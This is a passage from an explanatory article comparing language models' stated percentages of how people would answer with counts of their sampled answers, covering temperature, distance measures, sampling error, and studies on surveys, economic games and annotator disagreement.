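# Asking a language model how people disagree versus counting its own answers

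## Two ways to get a percentage from a language model

Language models are programs that predict how a piece of text continues. Developers train a large neural network to predict an enormous body of human writing, then usually train it further on instructions and people's preferences to make an assistant that answers questions. Because human writing contains many opinions, social scientists put survey questions to models before paying human respondents, or even instead of paying them. Engineers also have models label texts that people used to label. Where people disagree, a single answer from the model is of little use for either purpose, because the researcher wants to know what share of people would give each answer. The researcher can ask the model for that percentage, or ask it the original question many times and count the answers. On contested questions the two methods often give different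 results, and the model's stated percentage is usually closer to the real human figure than the count is.

People disagree about whether it is wrong for a woman to keep quiet after learning that her best friend's husband is having an affair. If a researcher asks a model "What share of people would call this wrong?", it might answer "55%". If the researcher instead asks "Is this wrong?" 40 times, each time in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence the next, the model might say "yes" every time, or 100% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common in the experiments.

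A model's *verbalized distribution* is the set of percentages it writes out when someone asks how a group would answer. Its *sampled frequencies* are the shares we get by counting its answers over separate calls. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests for models, makes the same distinction. Either the model answers repeatedly for individuals and the researcher adds up the answers, or it answers one question about the population and returns the whole distribution as text.

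### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token until the reply is complete. $T$ is the temperature, which the user can often set. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities as the network produces them. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and lower ones shift probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. As $T$ approaches 0, the program takes the highest-scoring token each time, so forty calls return the same answer even if another token scored almost as high.

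Raising the temperature is a weak remedy for forty identical answers. With two possible answers, the odds between them are $e^{d/T}$, where $d$ is the gap between their scores and $T$ is the temperature. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured gaps of more than 14 on some of their prompts to GPT-4o. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 means odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2, where the odds are still about 1,100 to one. Temperature also never changes the order of the answers, so if the highest-scoring answer is the one that a minority of people would give, no setting will put the majority's answer ahead of it.

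If the developer exposes the probabilities, a researcher can skip the forty calls. She lists the answers as A and B, reads the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescales the two to sum to 1. The results are the *option probabilities*, which *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) describes as the canonical way to measure a model's distribution of opinions. If the model replies with one letter at temperature 1, the sampled frequencies approach the option probabilities as the number of calls grows.

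They come apart once the model writes anything before its verdict. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give the general definition. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the reply $y$, and let $\varphi$ be the rule that reads an answer off a reply. The probability of answer $x$ is then

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

that is, the combined probability of every text that ends up giving that answer. There are usually far too many such texts to add up, which is why researchers count draws instead.

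Models asked to answer with a letter tend to favour an option for its position in the list or for its label. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided this by showing the model no options. The model replied in free text, as if to an interviewer, and a second model sorted each reply into one of the survey's categories. The sorting also introduces some error. Its agreement with a human expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

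For answers several words long, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. It also computes the average per token, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. Only the sum measures how likely the model is to write that answer. A percentage computed from the averages may be a useful score, but it does not correspond to any frequency.

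In a hybrid of the two methods, Meister and colleagues had models write a string of 30 letters in a single reply, as if 30 people had answered in turn. This resembles sampling, but each letter after the first depends on the letters already written, so the model can even out its tally as it goes, which it can't do across forty separate calls.

The written "55%" consists of tokens as well. The network's probability for the token "55" measures how likely it is to write that number, not how many people hold a view. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) point out in *Speak vs. Know* that nothing links the percentages a model writes to the probabilities that determine its own answer. The written figure can also change from one call to the next. Grief-Albert and colleagues took a single reading from assistant models, whose estimates were stable, but averaged several from models trained only to predict text.

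### The human split

Both numbers need to be compared with the *human split*, the share of a defined group of people who give each answer to a question. The group has to be defined because the share who think the woman should have told her friend depends on which people are asked.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models' answers to prompts such as "a fruit" with the first answers that American undergraduates gave around 2004. A broader population would likely have given more varied answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their models with survey answers from 2019, while the models' training text ran into 2024 and 2025. A model that misses the 2019 split may be wrong, or it may be giving a fair estimate for a later year. The researchers also dropped people who refused to answer and rescaled the rest, which is routine but changes who is in the group.

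A population's overall split can differ from the split in every group within it. If half of a population divides 90/10 on our question and the other half divides 30/70, the overall split is 60/40. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, list this among the limits of treating the human distribution as a single thing. They add that it is hard to tell real differences of opinion from careless answers, and that nobody is sure how many people need to be asked.

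*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) offers some evidence on that last point. It used a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, and trained small classifiers on the votes of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of them. About 10 votes per item gave the classifiers most of the available improvement in matching the share of people who chose each answer, but they needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about. Kohli expects the difference between the two tasks to hold elsewhere, though not the exact numbers. Most datasets in the field have three to five people per item. If a population divides 60/40, a random sample of five people will show the wrong majority almost a third of the time.

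### Distance and spread

The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is the *total variation distance*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The sum of the differences is halved because it counts each mismatch twice, once on the answer with too large a share and once on the answer with too small a share. With only two answers, the distance is the difference between the two distributions' shares of "wrong".

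*Spread* is how evenly a single distribution divides among the answers. For a yes/no question with a share $p$ of yeses, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 when everyone agrees and at most 0.25, at an even split. Entropy, $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures spread for any number of answers. For two answers, it ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

Suppose that 60 percent of the relevant group would call the woman's silence wrong. The table compares the model's two results with this split and adds two hypothetical alternatives.

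| | Share answering "wrong" | Distance from human split | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human split | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.971 |
| Verbalized distribution | 55% | 0.05 | 0.248 | 0.993 |
| Sampled frequencies, 40 of 40 | 100% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A fixed guess of 50/50 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.250 | 1 |
| The human split reversed | 40% | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.971 |

The forty identical answers do get the majority right. They contain nothing about the minority, and that costs them a distance of 0.40.

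The measures of spread don't show which answer is the majority, so a model that swaps the majority and the minority, as in the last row, still has exactly the right variance and entropy. Distance has a different weakness, shown in the row above. A program that writes "50/50" in reply to every question uses no information about people, but it scores much better than the sampled frequencies because this human split happens to be close to even.

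Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their people's answers to World Values Survey questions matched the percentages written by one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data included almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread nearly evenly across the options, so a flat guess fits them well. The researchers do not rule out a real similarity of opinion, but the flat guess seems the likelier explanation. Across the survey, the human answers had an average entropy of 0.766. Three models' written percentages were somewhat too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, while their option probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

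Total variation distance also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose half of a group answers "strongly agree" and half "agree". One prediction puts the second half at "disagree", and another puts it at "strongly disagree". Both are at a distance of 0.5, though the second is worse. Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition in predicting disagreement among annotators, used it for questions with ordered answers. For other questions it used Manhattan distance, which is total variation distance without the factor of one half. Order makes no difference when there are only two answers, and *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes that Wasserstein and Manhattan distance are then equivalent.

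Sometimes a researcher cares less about the exact shares than about which questions people will disagree on. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) measure this with a *variance correlation*, which is the correlation between the human variance and the predicted variance across items. This measure is not enough on its own, as their small examples show. If the true shares on two items are 0.4 and 0.5 and a model predicts 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is perfect, but the model badly understates the disagreement on both.

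Distance has the opposite weakness, because a prediction can be closer to the true shares and still get the wrong item as the more disputed one. If the true shares are 0.33 and 0.4, a prediction of 0.4 and 0.33 is off by 0.07 on average, while a prediction of 0.15 and 0.4 is off by 0.09 but has the items in the right order. If a model answers each question the same way on every call, all its variances are 0 and the correlation is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

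An average over many items can also hide predictions that got worse. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) applied a temperature adjustment to a small classifier, and its average distance from the votes of 100 people fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The classifier was badly wrong on fewer items, but it was also almost exactly right on fewer, because the adjustment pushed every prediction toward the middle, including those that were already accurate.

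### Few draws and few people

Counting a model's answers introduces sampling error. If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the share in $n$ independent calls has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At an even split with 10 draws that is about 0.16, so a model whose true split is 50/50 will quite often return 7 to 3. The standard error falls to 0.08 with 40 draws and to 0.035 with 200, the number Jang and colleagues used. Ni and colleagues drew 10 answers per item, which is adequate for an average over a thousand items but too few for a precise estimate on any one of them.

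This noise does not cancel out when the result is a distance, because being too high and being too low both count as error. Even a perfect sampler therefore has a measured error above zero, averaging 0.12 for 10 draws on an evenly split question. Meister and colleagues calculated the same error for their own surveys, most of which had more than two answers, and found that 30 draws from the true human distribution were on average 0.115 away from it. Arabi and colleagues subtract this expected error and report the remainder, which they call excess total variation. Small samples also make opinion look less varied than it is. The variance computed from $n$ draws is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, so five annotators understate it by a fifth.

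Chance does not explain forty yeses out of forty, though, because a model that said "no" 40 percent of the time would produce that run about once in 750 million attempts. But the run is compatible with a model that says "no" on up to about 7 percent of calls, so it doesn't show that the model never says "no."

The human percentage also has sampling error. If the 60 percent came from 100 people, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, the same size as the gap between it and the model's stated 55 percent. Those data aren't enough to conclude that the model was wrong.

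### Four things the number could mean

The "55%" and "100%" given so far are both percentages on the same question, but they may measure different things, so one isn't necessarily a better measurement than the other. A percentage attached to "this is wrong" could be an estimate of the share of some group who would say so. It could be a frequency, meaning how often the model itself returns that verdict, or the model's credence, meaning the confidence it states in the verdict. It could also be the model's prediction of its own frequency, such as how many times it would answer yes if asked forty times.

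People rarely confuse how sure they are of a judgement with how many others share it. Someone can be certain that a woman did wrong and still know that four in ten neighbours think otherwise. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which had people judge whether a text or a picture supports a statement, therefore measures the two separately, using the entropy of the annotators' answers for disagreement and each annotator's own report for confidence.

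A single probability from a model can easily be mistaken for several of these. Baan and colleagues (2024) ask whether an even distribution from a classifier means that people find all the answers plausible or that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. Their earlier paper shows what happens when a researcher judges one kind of number by the standard for the other. They imagined a classifier that reproduces the human split exactly on every item, and scored its confidence in the usual way, where a model that reports 70 percent should be right 70 percent of the time and "right" means agreeing with the majority. This classifier always picks the majority's answer, so it is always right, yet it reports only 60 percent where people split 60/40. Its calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Ni and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model has 100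 percent confidence in the majority's answer on an item that splits 60/40. That model has no calibration error, but its number doesn't show that anyone disagrees.

Asking a model to predict its own answers is another task. In one test in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model is given a question and its official answer, and asked how likely its own answer would be to match. In the paper's example, the official answer is A but five independent runs all gave B, so the accurate prediction is close to zero, whatever the model would now say about the merits of A. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses prompts that ask a model how it would actually behave, with "actually" in capitals.

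The wording of such prompts needs care. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents a model with an ethical dilemma and asks for its probabilities of taking action A and action B. This could be a request for the strength of the model's opinion or for a forecast of its behavior. Another prompt in the paper is clearer because it asks for the distribution that the model's "future self" will give after reasoning step by step.

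An estimate of other people's answers should match the human split. Sampled frequencies should match it too if the prompt told the model to imitate people. For example, if each of forty calls asks for the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, the answers should split close to 60/40. When the prompt only asks "Is this wrong?", forty yeses are not an error just because people split 60/40. A person with a settled opinion would also give the same answer every time. Judging a stated credence requires some account of which verdict is correct, and on a contested moral question people disagree about that. A prediction of the model's own answers should be checked only against those answers. If the model had given its 55 percent as a forecast of how many of its own forty replies would be yes, it would have been wrong by 45 points.

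## Predicting survey answers

Opinion surveys suit this comparison because pollsters have already asked thousands of people the same multiple-choice questions and published how the answers divided. Early work looked only at the model's own answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 Pew Research polls of Americans. It gives the split of human answers for all respondents and for 60 demographic groups. They put each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and treated the probabilities of the answer options, excluding refusal, as the model's opinion distribution.

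They scored a model's distribution $p$ against the human split $q$ on each question with

$$1-\frac{W(p,q)}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $N$ is the number of answers. Numbering the answers from 1 to $N$ makes $N-1$ the largest possible distance, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. On most topics, the models agreed with Americans as a whole about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model with extra training on human preferences, put more than 99 percent of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. Asking the models to answer as a member of some group usually moved them toward that group, but only modestly.

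The method Santurkar and colleagues used couldn't establish their conclusion that models like text-davinci-003 fail entirely to capture the subtleties of human opinion. The model's training text probably included many reports of approval ratings, and we can't tell from the probability it gave an answer's letter whether it could have reported such a rating if asked.

### One distribution, three formats

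Meister and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Opus and Haiku, and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They used the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options where the developer made these available. They also asked every model to write 30 answers in one reply and, separately, to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

They first tried the three formats on a biased coin. The prompt told GPT-4 the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The option probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds. The run of 30 flips and the written percentages came much closer, though the model could copy the percentages from the prompt. The option probabilities were wrong even though the prompt gave the full distribution, so when they miss the human split on a survey question, we can't infer that the model has no information about that split.

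For the survey tests, the researchers used three datasets:

- From OpinionQA they drew 100 questions on which American groups often disagree, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people.
- GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, supplied another 100, chosen for the largest disagreements between countries.
- They collected the third dataset themselves, by asking 346 people how likely they were to read each of 26 books from a list of 235 that The New York Times had picked out.

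The books were included to test tastes that reveal politics only indirectly. They also have the noisiest human split of the three, with about 18 ratings per book from each group. With four possible ratings and so few people, even a perfect prediction of the wider group's tastes would miss the recorded split by about 0.16 on average. That noise raises every method's distance, so it affects the absolute distances more than the methods' ranking.

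Each prompt named the group to imitate. Half of the comparisons used only this persona prompt. The other half added few-shot prompting, which showed the model five similar questions with the group's real percentages. To avoid giving the answer away through near-duplicates, the researchers took the ten most similar questions and kept the five whose answers were distributed most differently. The table gives the total variation distance from the human split, averaged over all three datasets and both kinds of prompt.

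| Model | Stated percentages | Run of 30 answers | Option probabilities | Option probabilities, temperature rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every answer an equal share would produce a distance of 0.363. All five models did better than this when they stated percentages or wrote a run of answers, but the three models with option probabilities all did worse when scored on those probabilities. GPT-4 had the second-best stated percentages and the worst option probabilities, so ranking the models by option probabilities would understate how well it can predict survey answers. The stated percentages were still well off, since a distance of 0.229 means that about 23 of every 100 answers were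 in the wrong category.

The formats ranked in much the same order on GlobalOpinionQA alone. GPT-4 scored 0.279 with stated percentages, 0.359 with a run of 30, and 0.484 with option probabilities. The flat guess scored 0.486 because opinion within a country is often lopsided. In Pakistan, for instance, 95 percent of respondents called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable.

### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

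Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and imitating it the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. They measure it as the percentage by which the error grows when a model writes out answers instead of percentages:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{distance of the run of 30}}{\text{distance of the stated percentages}}-1$$

The gap for GPT-4 was 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21 percent. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap, at 9 percent, and Opus had the largest, at 44 percent.

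Some of this would appear even in a model that sampled flawlessly, since 30 draws from the human split itself are 0.115 away from it on average. If that noise combines with a model's other errors as independent normal errors do, then a GPT-4 that drew its 30 answers at random from its own stated percentages would score about

$$\sqrt{0.229^2+0.115^2}\approx 0.256$$

The noise of 30 draws could therefore account for around half of GPT-4's gap, most of GPT-3.5's, and little more than a quarter of Opus's. These estimates are rough and probably too high, since a model that balances its answers as it writes them would have less noise than a random sampler.

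The coin test confirmed that a run of 30 answers in one reply can't replace 30 separate calls. GPT-4's probability of writing "H" changed with the flip's position in the run, so the flips were not repeated draws from one fixed distribution. Separate one-letter replies would follow the option probabilities. Using those probabilities in the formula instead of GPT-4's run of 30 increases the gap from 21 percent to 140 percent.

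### How much of the error is excess sharpness?

The option probabilities might rank the answers sensibly but still be far too high for the top answer. To test this, Meister and colleagues raised each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by $\tau$. For each dataset and kind of prompt, they looked for the $\tau$ that brought the probabilities closest to the real human answers. This requires the survey results, so the rescaled distances are a best case.

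GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, which closes about 86 percent of the gap between its option probabilities and its stated percentages. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.455 to 0.296, almost matching the distance for its stated percentages. Both results are better than the flat guess, so the option probabilities must have contained some information about which answers were more popular. Llama 3 70B's distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, which closes a tenth of its gap. On these figures, excess sharpness explains most of the gap for the OpenAI models but little of it for Llama.

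The test doesn't rule out that Llama's option probabilities were simply too sharp, because the rescaling may not have worked properly. A large enough $\tau$ turns any set of nonzero probabilities into the flat guess, which scores 0.363, so a well-fitted $\tau$ shouldn't leave Llama at 0.469. On GlobalOpinionQA, rescaling even raised Llama's distance from 0.455 to 0.491, although a $\tau$ of 1 would have left it unchanged. Perhaps the search covered too narrow a range of values, or the software recorded some letters as having zero probability, which rescaling can't change.

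### People guessing about other people

For comparison, Meister and colleagues had paid online workers estimate how a group would answer the OpinionQA and book questions, with four estimates per question. They left out GlobalOpinionQA because they doubted their workers would know enough about opinion in other countries. On these two datasets, the workers' estimates were 0.250 away from the actual human split, while GPT-4's stated percentages were 0.204 away. Four of the five models did better than the workers, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse, at 0.259.

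Meister and colleagues don't consider this much of an achievement. Americans are known to be poor judges of what the other party thinks, and asking a few people to guess a survey's results is no substitute for running it. Given only a persona prompt on OpinionQA, people estimated their own group's answers only slightly better than another group's (0.297 from the truth versus 0.322), and the difference was not statistically significant.

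The models also exaggerated what they had learned about groups. With only a persona prompt, the average simulated Democrat had a 13 percent chance of answering "very unlikely" when asked about reading a given book, and a 25 percent chance of answering "very likely". For real Democrats, the figures were 33 percent and 12 percent. Showing the models the group's answers about five other books greatly reduced this error, and such examples helped every model except GPT-3.5.

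### Asking the same thing many times

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and its runs of 30 don't show how separate calls would have done. *BehaviorBench*, whose latest version includes models from July 2026, has a closer test. Its researchers took records of people playing economic games and asked each model for a first move given only the rules, with 200 cases per game. The prompt described no player, so the moves could differ only through random sampling. They also asked each model for the distribution of moves in the population.

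All 13 general-purpose models with both results available did better when they stated the distribution than when they played. Moves run from 0 to 100, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Wasserstein distance from the human moves of 21.3 when it played and 5.4 when it stated the distribution. The distance fell from 24.9 to 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from 26.7 to 8.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These models are much newer than GPT-4, and the difference between their two results is larger than the difference between GPT-4's stated percentages and its run of 30.

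The scores for the Dictator game suggest why. In this game, a player decides how to divide a sum of money with someone else, and people make a wide range of choices. All nine proprietary models had exactly the same distance from the human moves, 25.8. Nine models from three companies would be very unlikely to match exactly if their moves varied, so most likely they all picked the same division on practically every call.

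In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 92 survey questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a global poll about science and health. For stated percentages, they averaged three replies. For repeated answers, they asked each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. In a third condition, they asked five paraphrases of the question once each, in case the exact wording was keeping the answers from varying. They used the score of Santurkar and colleagues, multiplied by 100.

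Across the five main models, with no group named in the prompt, stated percentages scored 80.1 on average, compared with 64.0 for repeated answers and 64.1 for paraphrased questions, so rewording the question barely changed the average. Stated percentages scored highest on all three surveys. Their lead was smallest on OpinionQA, where they scored 83.5, compared with 72.5 for repeated answers and 75.2 for paraphrased questions. Naming the demographic group in the prompt changed the averages by at most a few points.

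The design somewhat favours stated percentages. Five answers can only produce shares in steps of 20 points. If people divide evenly between two answers, a perfect sampler with five draws will miss by 19 points on average and score about 81. A temperature of 0.7 also concentrates the answers more than the usual setting of 1. A fairer test would have used more draws at a temperature of 1, though this seems unlikely to have closed a 16-point gap for models that give nearly the same answer every time.

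One of the five models, OLMo-2-7B, was an exception. On OpinionQA it scored 65.4 with stated percentages and 72.3 with repeated answers, and repeated answers also scored higher on the science and health poll. A model's size doesn't reliably predict which method will work better. OLMo-2-7B is far smaller than the other open models in the comparison, which could explain weak numerical estimates, but its stated percentages scored 86.6 on the World Values Survey, the best of all five models.

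### Correcting the answers afterwards

Kambhatla and colleagues also tested whether a simple correction could improve the weaker methods. They trained a regression on real survey results to estimate the human share from the model's share. If a model's estimates tended to be 60 percent when the human share was 25 percent, the regression would lower them. They then applied it to questions that weren't in the training data. This method is more flexible than rescaling temperature, but it also needs human data. One to ten example distributions were often enough.

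After the correction, the average for stated percentages rose to 85.1, and repeated and paraphrased answers both reached 84.6. On OpinionQA the order reversed, with repeated answers at 89.1 and stated percentages at 86.7. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less once a researcher can correct the results.

That is good advice for someone who wants an estimate and has some survey data. But the repeated answers may not have contained as much information as the stated percentages. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method had a corrected score of exactly 80.3, although their uncorrected scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression ignored the model's numbers and returned nearly the same distribution for any input. If so, most of the improvement on that survey came from discarding the models'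 output, and the uncorrected percentages from four of the five models were worse there than a fixed guess.

### Asking about one person at a time

Researchers who simulate surveys usually describe a different respondent in each prompt rather than repeating the same one. They then add up the answers, which can vary across respondents even if the model would always give the same answer about any one person.

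In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used such profiles for both methods. They took 10 questions from the General Social Survey of Americans and 16 from the World Values Survey, and sampled about 100 real respondents per question. They gave a model each respondent's age, sex, education and a few other details. The model either chose one answer for that person or gave a probability for every answer, and the researchers pooled the results. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

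The error measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and runs from 0 to 1. A small value can still mean a large error. On a question that splits 60/40, a guess of 50/50 scores only 0.007 and a guess of 90/10 scores 0.09. On the American questions, the pooled probabilities scored 0.011 to 0.023 and the pooled single answers 0.056 to 0.090. On the World Values Survey, the three models that gave mostly usable replies scored 0.037 to 0.046 with probabilities and 0.27 to 0.38 with single answers. Describing a different person each time didn't restore the missing variety.

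Chen and colleagues overstate the match when they call the American results essentially the human distribution. For a question with two answers, a divergence of 0.011 to 0.023 corresponds to an error of roughly 12 to 18 percentage points. The advantage over single answers is still real, and it remained when the researchers reweighted their sample to match the population.

The advantage was only in predicting totals. When Chen and colleagues took the most probable answer from Sonnet's distribution for each person on the World Values Survey, it was right 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 23.6 percent for Sonnet's single answers. A lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics was right 38.8 percent of the time. Asking for probabilities also didn't stop Sonnet from exaggerating how much people's answers depend on their group. On the American questions, the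 share of variation explained by group membership was typically 8 points too high in its single answers and 10 points too high in its probabilities. Llama 70B did exaggerate less when asked for probabilities, especially on the World Values Survey.

Some models also have trouble producing a valid distribution. On the World Values Survey, where many questions have ten possible answers, 85 percent of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's distributions were unusable, as were 40 percent of Haiku's. Sonnet and the larger Llama had no such failures. The researchers capped replies at 100 tokens, which leaves little room for ten labelled probabilities and any introduction, so the cap may have caused some of the failures. Averaging only the valid replies makes a model that fails this often look better than it is.

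### When individual predictions do better

*BehaviorBench* tests how a model's predictions change as it learns more about each person. Its survey data come from a 50-item personality questionnaire with a five-point scale. The model predicts a person's answer from demographics in one task, from the person's earlier answers in another, and from all 49 other answers in a third. In the table, "person by person" is the Wasserstein distance from the human answers when the researchers pool these predictions, and "stated" is the distance when the model describes the population directly. Resampling the human answers gives a distance of about 0.26, which is roughly the best any method could do.

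| Model and method | Demographics | Earlier answers | All 49 other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, person by person | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5, stated | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, person by person | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, person by person | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
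| Centaur-70B, person by person | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Centaur-70B, stated | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

For the three general-purpose models, the stated distributions stay about equally good while the pooled predictions improve from left to right. When the model is given 49 of each person's answers, the pooled predictions are closer to the human split. The same was true of all but one (Qwen3-4B) of the 13 general-purpose models with both results. This makes sense if the variety in the pooled predictions comes from the people described in the prompts. Given only a person's sex and age, the model falls back on a typical answer, while 49 answers often show that the person isn't typical. Researchers with that much information about everyone in a sample may get better results by predicting each person's answers separately, but few surveys collect it.

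A task about age gave the same result, though the reason is less clear. The models had to guess a respondent's age from five personality scores, which can't reveal much about it. Even so, 11 of the 13 general-purpose models came closer to the real ages by pooling individual guesses than by describing the population's ages. The respondents had taken a personality test online, and their median age was 22. When asked about the whole group, the models may have described a broader and older public than the one that takes such tests.

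Centaur-70B does better predicting answers person by person than stating the distribution in every column of the table, even when it is given only demographics. Its developers fine-tuned a general model on records of what participants did in psychology experiments, so it was trained to answer as many different individuals. Averaged over the nine tasks that *BehaviorBench* scores against a population, its predictions had 93 percent of the standard deviation of the human answers, compared with 53 to 70 percent for the general-purpose models near the top of the rankings. But among the 17 models that also stated distributions, Centaur had the worst average rank at describing them. In the economic games, the distributions it stated were at a distance of 32.3 from the human ones, nearly twice the 16.9 it got by playing.

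## Predicting how annotators split over offensive and emotional text

Companies and researchers pay people to label texts, for example to train a filter for abusive posts. Several annotators usually read each text, and they often disagree about whether a joke is hateful or a comment sounds annoyed. Predicting these splits differs from predicting survey answers. A model may have been trained on a poll's published results, but hardly anyone writes about how five people labeled one Reddit comment, so the model has to estimate the split from the text itself. Annotators also agree completely on many texts, which is rare in surveys.

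Two studies of offensive and emotional text compared the percentages a language model states with counts of its sampled answers, and they reached opposite results. Their prompts also asked for different things, which matters at least as much as the difference in results.

### Tests that never asked for the split

Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, measured disagreement only through the models' own answers. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a reader decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most items had verdicts from 100 people, which made the estimate of the human split unusually precise. The prompt told the model to "determine if the hypothesis can be inferred from the premise". The researchers either counted a model's answers over many calls at a temperature of 1 or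 read its option probabilities, depending on which method suited the model better.

On the 100 items people disagreed about most, the option probabilities of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had an average total variation distance of 0.494 from the human split. Across the full datasets, the entropy of these probabilities was below 0.1 on most items, although the human answers were widely spread.

Stable Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, had the lowest distance on the disputed items, 0.240, but was the worst at the task. On one dataset with three possible answers, it chose the majority's answer 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Lee and colleagues call its low distance a coincidence, but its answers were spread almost evenly across the options, which produces a low distance on items chosen because people are divided.

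Lee and colleagues found that the answers of the language models they tested poorly predicted human disagreement. They concluded that language models fail to capture this disagreement, but, like Santurkar and colleagues in their survey study, they didn't ask text-davinci-003 to estimate how people would split.

How much newer models' own answers vary is still a weak guide to how much annotators disagree. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, where three to five people had labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters to list the emotions in each comment, ten times at each of four temperatures. The entropy of each model's pooled labels had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with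 the entropy of the annotators' labels. RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, reached 0.47, so the comments contain more information about disagreement than the four models' answers captured.

Even these weak correlations may depend little on a model changing its answer between calls. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was 0.216 at a temperature of 0, where ten calls return nearly the same reply, and 0.209 at a temperature of 1. The prompt told the model to select every emotion that applied, so a single reply with three emotions already counts as spread. For this model, the correlation seems mostly to measure whether the model lists more emotions for comments people disagree about.

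### Asking for the annotators' split

Ni and colleagues made the comparison that these studies lack, using five datasets. The Gab Hate Corpus contains annotators' judgments of whether posts from the social network Gab were hate speech, and HelpSteer2 records people's preferences between chatbot replies. The other three are yes/no tasks that they made from GoEmotions, on whether a comment expressed a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. They kept only items with at least four annotators, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button.

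The study used a random sample of 1,000 items and a contested sample of 200 from each dataset. On each contested item, at least two annotators had disagreed with the majority, and the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes.

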